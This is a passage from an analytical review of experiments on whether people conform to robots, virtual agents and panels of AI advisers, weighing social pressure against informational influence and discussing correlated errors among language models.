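The "computers are social actors" hypothesis requires none of these beliefs. If people respond automatically to a face or a voice, a robot could exert pressure even on someone who says it has no opinions. In Lefkeli and colleagues' experiment, students challenged the small robot Cozmo, protested and argued with it, but afterwards rated its mental capacities low. The researchers think the students were reluctant to admit that they had treated it as having a mind. However, people also swear at printers, so arguing with a robot doesn't necessarily show that they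 care what it thinks of them.

### A human-like body

A human-like appearance could make a machine's disapproval more unpleasant or make the machine seem more competent, and either would increase conformity.

| Robot | Assumed accuracy | N when it sees the answer | Remaining confidence | Choice if it can't see the answer | Choice if it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0.05V | 55% | Keeps own | Keeps own |
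| Human-like, seems more competent | 70% | 0.05V | 44% | Yields | Yields |
| Human-like, exerts more pressure | 60% | 0.3V | 55% | Keeps own | Yields |

Hiding the participant's final answer from the robot would distinguish the two explanations. None of the experiments on appearance below did this, so their evidence is less direct.

In a study by Zonca and colleagues, one group followed the humanoid robot iCub more than another group followed a computer. The robot group also rated its machine's accuracy higher, at 6.24 out of 10 compared with 5.52. Both groups rated their own accuracy a little over 6. Since people followed a machine more when they rated it higher, this suggests that the robot's body, or the meeting at which it pointed at a tablet, increased its influence mainly by making it seem more capable. With 25 people in each group, however, the difference in ratings could be due to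 chance.

Cozmo's displays of feeling made students more willing to change their preferences in the first analysis, but the reason is ambiguous in the same way. Students may have thought an emotional robot was a better judge of taste, or they may have been more reluctant to disappoint it.

In *Listen to My Body*, Artstein, Traum and colleagues compared the influence of a robot with that of a virtual agent. Forty people ranked two lists of items by how useful they would be for survival, one in the desert and the other on the moon. They discussed one list with Niki, a Nao robot, and the other with Julie, a virtual woman who appeared only as a voice and a still picture during these tasks. A hidden operator chose what both agents said. Participants could then change their ranking, and the researchers measured how much closer it moved to the agent's.

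Both agents influenced people, with no significant difference between them. But participants preferred the robot, felt more rapport with it, and believed it had more influence. A human-like body can evidently make people like a machine more without making them agree with it more. The comparison is rough, because the robot, Niki, seemed like a male child and Julie like an adult woman. People may have expected an adult to know more about survival, in which case Julie's apparent competence could have offset Niki's likeability.

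Realistic movement has not made a clear difference either. In the virtual-reality experiment where four people followed a group of virtual humans to a wrong answer, Kyrlitsias also varied how realistically the virtual humans behaved and found no effect on conformity. But participants gave only seven wrong answers in total, too few for a useful comparison. In the later, harder version of the experiment, eye contact from the virtual humans had no significant effect.

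### A short conversation first

The New Zealand researchers whose robots failed to influence adults had suggested that people might accept a robot as a peer if it chatted with them first. Artstein and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. Between the two survival tasks, participants had a friendly chat with the agent for the second task. It asked seven questions, such as where they were from and what music they liked, commented on their answers and told short anecdotes about itself. After allowing for differences between the tasks, the researchers found that people moved their rankings further towards this agent's than towards the first agent's.

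The familiar agent always came second, so practice could also explain the increase. By then, participants knew how the discussion worked and had heard one machine give sensible reasons. In a third task, where they discussed artworks with both agents at once, the agent they had chatted with was not significantly more influential than the other. Even if the chat caused the increase, it may have done so by showing that the machine could hold a conversation, which is evidence of competence as well as a reason to like it.

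Belonging might matter more to people who lack company, but the South Korean participants who felt most excluded conformed less to AI, not more.

### Believing that a person is in control

A virtual character can look and sound the same whether a person or a program controls it. If people want approval only from other people, they should feel more pressure when they think a person is in control. If they respond automatically to a face and voice, this belief should make little difference.

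*The Niki and Julie Corpus*, by Artstein, Boberg and colleagues, describes an experiment that varied who participants believed controlled Julie and the kind of argument she used. The 121 participants ranked artworks in the order they would save them from a fire. The researchers told about half of them that Julie was autonomous and the rest that a person operated her, although a person operated her in both cases. In the informational version, Julie argued, for example, that a cat statue should come last because it was made of tough metal and would survive the fire. In the normative version, she said it should come last because she hated cats.

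Informational arguments changed people's rankings more than normative ones. Khooshabeh and Lucas (2018), in *Virtual Human Role Players for Studying Social Factors in Organizational Decision Making*, add that the effect of normative arguments did not depend on whether people thought a human controlled Julie. Informational arguments seemed to work better when people thought she was autonomous, but this interaction only approached statistical significance. Artstein and colleagues report it without that qualification. This may be the experiment with artworks that Riva and colleagues attribute to Lucas and others, so the two accounts should not count as separate evidence.

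The result counts against the idea that a human operator adds social pressure, but "I hate cats" puts little pressure on people. They learn how to please Julie, but not that she will think worse of them if they don't. It is also a poor reason to let a statue burn, so people could have dismissed it whoever was speaking. And if a person is operating a character called Julie, it isn't clear whose dislike of cats the participant should care about. A better test would keep Julie's reasons the same and vary whether she seemed disappointed when the participant disagreed.

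Other experiments have found little effect from believing that a human controls the agent. In Bocian and colleagues' experiment, this belief made no significant difference to how often participants changed their moral judgements. Kyrlitsias found no effect on line judgements, although this comparison was also based on few wrong answers.

These results do not show that people respond to programs as they do to other people, because an unseen operator whom participants will never meet may also have little power to embarrass them. In the formula, telling people that a human is in control raises j, the chance that someone thinks worse of them, but c may stay low.

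### Robots that voice disapproval

Katsila tried to make her robots clearly appear to notice and mind disagreement. The robots were wheeled machines, each with a speaker and a camera fitted with a pair of glasses. They introduced themselves by name and turned towards the participant when it was the participant's turn to answer. In one of the experiment's two versions, they also reacted to each answer. If the participant agreed with them, they said things like "Awesome!" If not, they laughed or said things like "Seriously?" or "Of course not!"

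Each participant judged 15 sets of lines. The robots gave a wrong answer on five sets, only one of which was easy. On another five, two of the three lines were the same length, so two answers were right, and the robots always named the one that people working alone usually didn't choose. Katsila published every participant's answers, which give the following counts.

| Group | People | Gave the robots' wrong answer | Chose the robots' line when two were right |
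|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6 | 6 of 30 (20%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Four robots that only looked | 10 | 7 of 50 (14%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Four robots that also reacted | 10 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Six robots that also reacted | 10 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

People followed four robots to a wrong answer about twice as often when the robots reacted as when they only looked. Katsila's analysis found a significant effect of these reactions (p = 0.037), but it treated every answer as independent and combined the people whose robots only looked with those who worked alone. Comparing each person's total across the two four-robot groups gives a p-value of about 0.08. The increase over working alone is also small, though the solo figure is probably too high because Katsila chose the robots' wrong answers after seeing the solo group's answers, and often picked a mistake that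 someone had already made.

The easy set is more informative about pressure. It came near the end, after the robots had had many chances to jeer, and none of the 20 people with reacting robots gave the robots' wrong answer. Because each person gave only one answer in this set, the true rate of conformity could still be as high as about 14 per cent. The disapproval was evidently not strong enough to make most people say something they could see was false.

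On the sets with two right answers, even slight pressure should be enough to make people agree with the robots, because someone who sees that both lines fit is still right if they name the robots' line. The robots did have a large effect on these sets, but those that reacted were no more influential than those that only looked. Perhaps the robots' answers drew attention to a line that people would otherwise have overlooked. This would be informational influence, which the robots would not increase by laughing at people.

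Participants did not report significantly more pressure when the robots reacted, but some were clearly uncomfortable. One wrote that they felt "stared at and insulted", and another whispered their answers when they disagreed with the robots. A couple of others became irritated and contradicted the robots aggressively, even when the line the robots chose was as good as theirs. Disapproval can make some people yield and others resist, so larger effects in opposite directions may average out to a small one.

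Katsila also noticed that the people who conformed most on ambiguous lines knew the least about technology and were most easily convinced that the robots could see. Doctoral students who had worked with robots conformed less. This pattern could reflect normative or informational influence, because believing that a robot can see makes both its disapproval and its answer more credible. Reactions such as "Wrong!" could also exert either influence, because they express disapproval and sound as if they come from someone who knows the answer. Researchers could separate the two influences by comparing robots that laugh at people with robots that calmly report the same disagreement.

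### After playing as an avatar

Social pressure might also depend on the person's state of mind. In *Virtually compliant*, Weger, Loughnan and colleagues tested whether people conform more to computers after playing a video game in which they explore a virtual world through the eyes of an avatar. The Psychonomic Society's *People conform* describes the procedure. After the game, participants did an apparently unrelated task in which they chose the better of two job candidates 30 times. Before each choice, they saw recommendations from two algorithms that were supposedly being developed to select applicants. On nearly half of the trials, the algorithms recommended the lower-scoring candidate.

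People who had played the game followed these wrong recommendations more often than people who had surfed the internet or watched someone else play. Weger and colleagues suggest that, because choosing the candidate with the higher combined score required arithmetic, people may have assumed that a computer could do it better than they could. But the algorithms were the same in every condition, so Weger and colleagues also suggest that the difference between conditions might instead mean that playing as an avatar makes people want to belong with computers or gain their approval.

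The experiment does not establish the second explanation, because spending time in the game's convincing virtual world could also have made computers seem more competent. Players may also have been more tired or distracted than the other participants and less inclined to check the scores. The algorithms had no face, voice or apparent way of rejecting anyone, so they lacked most of the features that should make people reluctant to disagree.

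### When the machine gives way first

In most of these experiments, the problem is that anything that makes an agent more socially important may also make it seem better informed. Reciprocity, in which people give more weight to the opinions of someone who has given weight to theirs, avoids this problem because normative and informational influence should have opposite effects.

Suppose two people estimate a distance and each can move towards the other's estimate. If their typical errors are s_own and s_partner, the weighting formula implies that the weights they should give each other add up to 1:

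s_own² / (s_own² + s_partner²) + s_partner² / (s_own² + s_partner²) = 1

A partner who moves 70 per cent of the way towards someone's estimate is behaving as if that person were more accurate. If the person accepts this, they should move only 30 per cent of the way towards the partner's estimate. If the partner moves only 20 per cent, the person should move 80 per cent. Someone who cares only about accuracy should therefore rely less on a partner who yields, while someone who wants to return a courtesy or keep the partner listening should rely on that partner more.

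In *Reciprocity of social influence*, people relied more on a human partner who had yielded to them. Zonca and colleagues ran a turn-taking experiment to test whether this extends to machines, with 50 people working with either the iCub robot or a computer. In one part of the experiment the machine moved a long way towards the participant's estimates, and in the other it mostly kept to its own.

People gave the machine's estimates about 2 percentage points less weight when it yielded than when it did not, with both the robot and the computer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The more the machine yielded, the less accurate people rated it compared with themselves, which is the direction the formula predicts.

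When a study finds no reciprocity towards a robot, the robot may have exerted no social influence, or a courtesy effect may have cancelled out a loss of trust. Zonca and colleagues favour a limited version of the second explanation, because people's first estimates suggested that they had lost confidence in the yielding robot, while their visible final answers did not.

The comparison with the computer makes the goodwill explanation less convincing. People gave the computer 3 to 4 points more weight in both parts than they had in an earlier task without turn-taking, and their own estimates became more accurate. The robot gained no significant influence in either part. If yielding had earned the robot goodwill, one might expect yielding to have increased its influence more than the computer's, but the difference between the two parts was almost identical for both machines.

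Courtesy could still have made up for a greater loss of trust in the robot, since only the robot's partners became less accurate when it yielded. But this inference assumes that the accuracy of people's first estimates reflects their trust. The small drop in the robot's influence once it had no turns left is also inconclusive.

Zonca and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might not treat a robot as they treat a human partner. People may not think that ignoring a robot harms it, may interpret its yielding as uncertainty rather than friendliness, or may doubt that their own behaviour will affect what it does next. The experiment gave participants little reason to think otherwise, because they had only heard a short scripted greeting from iCub and did the task in another room, where they saw its answers as lines on a screen.

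## Advice from several AI systems at once

People can now ask several AI systems the same question and compare the answers. If all the systems contradict the person who asked, the situation resembles Asch's experiment, with AI advisers in place of the confederates. But the questions are usually much harder than Asch's line comparisons, so people have more reason to listen to the advisers. The advisers may make the same mistakes, though, because developers often train them on similar data.

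### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba ran an experiment on AI advice with 348 people recruited online in Japan. Each participant used short profiles to make 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. For each one, they gave a first answer, read the advice and answered again.

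The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the profile. The researchers used trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70 per cent). Participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time. A language model turned the main reasons for each tree's prediction into a short explanation.

In the main study, 260 people received advice from one, three or five trees. The number of advisers had no statistically significant effect on how often people switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it. With one, three and five advisers, the switch rate was 54, 64 and 60 per cent for income, 33, 40 and 40 per cent for reoffending, and 43, 45 and 40 per cent for dating. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (73.7 per cent against 70.6) and on dating, but five advisers were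 not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers mattered much more. The margin in this table is the number of advisers who disagreed with the participant's first answer minus the number who agreed with it.

| Advisers against the first answer | Margin | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
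| 3 of 5 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

In the log-odds model, an independent adviser that supports a person cancels out an equally accurate one that disagrees, so only the margin between the two sides should matter. The switch rates roughly follow this rule. This helps explain why panel size made so little difference, since a larger panel can reach a larger margin but is less likely to be unanimous.

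At the same margin, though, people switched less when the panel was larger and divided. Tsuchiya and Baba think a single dissenting adviser reduces the pressure to conform, as a truthful partner did for Asch's participants. But a dissenter is also a sign that the case is hard and the other advisers may be less reliable on it than usual.

### Were the unanimous cases easier?

Whether the advisers agreed depended on the profile, not on random assignment, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the others in ways that affected switching.

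Participants' initial confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, give some idea of how hard the cases felt. In the groups with three advisers, people were more confident on unanimous cases than on split ones for income (3.90 against 3.47) and dating (3.86 against 3.58). They still switched far more on the unanimous cases, although higher confidence should have made them less willing to switch. For reoffending, confidence was almost the same (3.66 against 3.69), but the switch rate was twice as high on unanimous cases.

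These averages include the cases on which people agreed with the panel from the start, so we can't tell from them how confident people were when the panel contradicted them. Someone who disagrees with three advisers on an easy case may have missed something in the profile. If they then notice it in an explanation, they will switch because they have seen their mistake, and one adviser might have been enough. To rule this out, researchers would need to show different people the same case with different numbers of advisers in agreement.

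Participants also trusted unanimous panels more than the panels' accuracy justified. When all three advisers contradicted a participant about income, the participant switched 84 per cent of the time and ended up right 57 per cent of the time. There were only two possible answers, so switching meant adopting the panel's answer. The panel's accuracy on these cases could differ from the participants' only because of the 16 per cent in which they did not switch, so it must lie between 41 and 73 per cent.

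If the three advisers had made independent errors, they would have been right in about 88 per cent of the cases where they all contradicted someone who was 64 per cent accurate. With five advisers, the same reasoning gives an expected accuracy of 97 per cent and an actual accuracy of 44 to 68 per cent. The trees evidently made many of the same mistakes, which is unsurprising because the researchers had built them all from the same 500 training cases.

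This trust led people to give up correct answers when the panel was wrong. In the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer was correct abandoned it 79 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 40 per cent of the time if it was split.

### Evidence or pressure?

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that the panels exerted both informational and normative influence, but their evidence for normative influence is weak. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the pressure they felt from the AI at only 1.10 to 1.59 on average, depending on the group. People with several advisers reported hardly more pressure than people with one.

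The researchers then tested whether people who felt more pressure switched more often, which they took as a sign of normative influence. They also tested whether people who thought the AI was more intelligent than they were switched more often, which they took as a sign of informational influence. Across three tasks and three panel sizes, three of the 18 correlations were significant.

Felt pressure correlated significantly with switching only for reoffending with five advisers (0.42). Perceived intelligence did so for reoffending with three advisers (0.43) and for income with five (0.48). The paper's text gives the last result as income with three advisers, but two of its tables put that correlation at −0.08, so the text is probably wrong. If none of the 18 relationships were real and the tests were independent, three or more would still come out significant about 6 per cent of the time.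 The results are also inconsistent, since perceived intelligence had almost no relationship with switching for reoffending with five advisers.

The paper also argues that participants were not just counting votes, because accuracy would then have kept rising as the panel grew. This doesn't follow if the advisers share mistakes, since a larger panel's majority may be no more accurate. The participants' written comments are more direct evidence of their motives. One participant wrote that the majority seemed more correct, and another felt obliged to go along with it. At least a few people seem to have had each motive, but the comments don't show how common either was.

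Another 88 people received advice from three trees presented with human faces, names and a conversational style. A separate check confirmed that people found these advisers more human-like, but the switch rate did not change significantly on any task. People did not feel significantly more pressure on average either, and on the income task they felt less (1.03 against 1.59). In this group, people who felt more pressure did switch more often (0.42), and one complained that an adviser called William was "a bit pushy". A face may make disapproval easier to imagine, but nothing suggested to participants that these advisers would notice or mind their final answer.

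### Groups of agents with an opinion

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, found nearly the opposite pattern of motives when people discussed social issues. Just over 90 people chatted by text with one, three or five language-model agents about self-driving cars and violent video games. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. They presented the same arguments in every condition, divided among the agents, so a larger group offered no additional reasons.

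When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one, but people felt more obliged to agree with five, by about 0.7 or 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. When asked directly, 3 per cent of people said they felt pressure with one agent, 12 per cent with three and 20 per cent with five. Ratings of informational influence did not change reliably with the number of agents.

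Song and colleagues suggest that people think of AI agents as running on the same system, so they treat agreement among the agents as one opinion repeated. Tsuchiya and Baba present their own results as a counterexample, noting that their tasks had correct answers. Both could be right, because people have less reason to treat a vote as evidence on a question without a correct answer, such as whether self-driving cars are a good idea.

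The discussion experiment was not a strong test of informational influence. One of the questions meant to measure it asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who had yielded to pressure could also say yes. Pressure was most common with five agents, but opinions shifted most with three. Song and colleagues propose that five agents were so insistent that people resisted to protect their freedom of choice. With only about 30 people per group, chance could also explain this difference.

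Some of the pressure may have come from the separate host agent that ran the discussion, as well as from the number of agents. Some participants who felt left out mentioned the host's announcement that all the other agents agreed. People talking to a single agent could not have had that experience. Even with five agents, only six people reported pressure, so normative influence on the rest must have been weak or unnoticed.

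### Watching an AI being persuaded

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating by text with an AI that tried to persuade them. In three of the four groups, they were joined by a companion, a second AI called Yuu, which received the same advice and began by raising objections. Yuu came to agree in the third of five turns in two of these groups, and never agreed in the other. Some participants also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

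On a five-point scale, the researchers measured how far people's intentions about eating exceeded their current habits. The published differences between groups imply the following changes compared with people who had no companion.

| Companion | Difference in attitude change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted first, then was persuaded | +0.27 | No |
| Was persuaded, no chat first | −0.16 | No |
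| Chatted first, was never persuaded | −0.36 | Yes |

The title therefore overstates what the experiment found. Adding an AI that changed its mind did not make people significantly easier to persuade than adding no AI. The clearest result was that adding an AI that stayed unconvinced made persuasion less effective. It may have given people objections, or made them more comfortable keeping their own.

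Participants' acceptance rose sharply in the turn when Yuu gave in, but they rated their acceptance at each point in retrospect, after the conversation. They had also started out less receptive than people without a companion, probably because of Yuu's early objections, so part of the rise was catching up.

When Yuu was persuaded, people who had chatted with it first changed their attitudes more than people who had not. This may be because they liked Yuu and wanted to agree with it, which would be normative influence. Chatting alone can't have been enough, since people who chatted with a Yuu that stayed unconvinced changed least. However, Sasaki and Inaba did not measure liking or felt pressure, and people may also have given more weight to the judgement of a companion that had just talked sensibly about everyday habits.

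### Human and AI clinicians on the same team

Zhong and colleagues had people weigh a patient's symptom against diagnoses from human and AI clinicians. When two sources were equally accurate, the researchers counted any extra weight given to one of them as normative influence. A weight of 1 means that someone used a source exactly as much as its accuracy justified. In the first experiment, participants gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, human clinicians 1.00 and AI clinicians 0.87. The difference between human and AI clinicians was small but statistically significant.

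Human advice influenced people more than AI advice did, and the difference was clearest when the evidence was evenly balanced. People chose the symptom's disease 69 per cent of the time when the symptom and one human pointed to it and two AIs pointed to the other disease, but 57 per cent of the time when the symptom and one AI opposed two humans.

The second experiment, with 50 participants, set three human clinicians against one AI clinician, or the reverse, and displayed each clinician's accuracy. People followed the three about 75 per cent of the time when they were more accurate than the fourth, and about 32 per cent of the time when they were less accurate. Human and AI clinicians each received a weight of 0.30, so by the researchers' definition, normative influence appeared in the first experiment but not in the second. The low weights also suggest that people struggled with the extra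 information. Even when the evidence made one disease 99 per cent likely, they chose it only 68 per cent of the time.

Zhong and colleagues mention another possible reason for the lower weight on AI advice in the first experiment: people may have seen several AI clinicians as a single entity. If so, the preference for humans should disappear when there is only one clinician of each kind. With one of each, people followed the symptom 87 per cent of the time if the human supported it and 81 per cent if the AI did. That difference was not significant, but it was about as large as in some of the cases with two AIs, so the results don't settle the matter. Anyone who treated the AIs as one would also have had to disbelieve the instructions, which said that each clinician had received independent information.

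### When agreement among models is good evidence

People often have good reason to doubt that real AI systems are independent of one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if errors were random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Asking a rival company's chatbot is therefore not a reliable way to get an independent opinion.

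Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If n advisers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent information as

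n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

advisers. For these three models, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Ten judges built from smaller models, with an average correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5.

Suppose two AI models are each right 92 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. The odds that one model's answer is right are 11.5 to 1. If the second model agrees and its errors are independent, the odds rise to 132 to 1, or 99 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the odds rise only to about 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, so the second opinion should raise a person's confidence, but by much less than if the errors were independent.

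Agreement between models can still be good evidence, because one accurate model is good evidence by itself. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time. A panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was right only 91.5 per cent of the time, although its members' errors were more independent. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, consulting all three leading models was no better than consulting one, as their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time and the individual models averaged 71 per cent.

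The majority answer from several AI systems can be less accurate than the answer from the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

People also share errors, but apparently fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three humans to about 1.9 to 2.5. Someone who gives more weight to agreement among humans than among equally accurate models may therefore be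 reasoning well rather than yielding to social pressure.

When AI advisers all agree, a user who sees only their answers can't tell whether they are right or have all made the same mistake. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that the rate of disagreement over many questions can help, because independent advisers who are sometimes wrong should often disagree. Three independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time should be unanimous on only 37 per cent of questions, and five on 17 per cent. A panel that agrees much more often may be answering easy questions, or its members may be making the same errors.

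The published averages from Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment imply that panels of three decision trees were unanimous on about two thirds of the income cases. Some of those cases were probably easy, but the panels did poorly when they contradicted participants, which suggests that the trees also often made the same errors.

### Do people allow for shared errors?

People often fail to make this allowance when they weigh evidence in general. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which both individuals and small groups often treated related signals as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the consequences for someone who combines their own information with an AI's. If the two overlap, the person counts the shared part twice and trusts the combined result too much.

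Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched their answers more often when three AI advisers agreed than when there was only one, by 20 to 30 percentage points on every task. They therefore did not treat the advisers as copies of one program, since three copies would have persuaded them no more than one did. Part of the gap could reflect differences between the cases. On the income task, people followed unanimous panels more than 80% of the time, even though the panels that contradicted them were often wrong. They had little chance to notice these errors because they saw the correct answers only in three practice cases.

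Participants who discussed social issues may have been more sceptical, if Song and colleagues are right that they heard the agents' agreement as repetition. But this is an explanation for a missing effect, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the agents were independent. A direct test would give everyone the same unanimous advice, but tell some people that it came from copies of one model and others that it came from advisers built by separate teams from different data. If people allow for shared errors, those told about the copies should follow the advice less.
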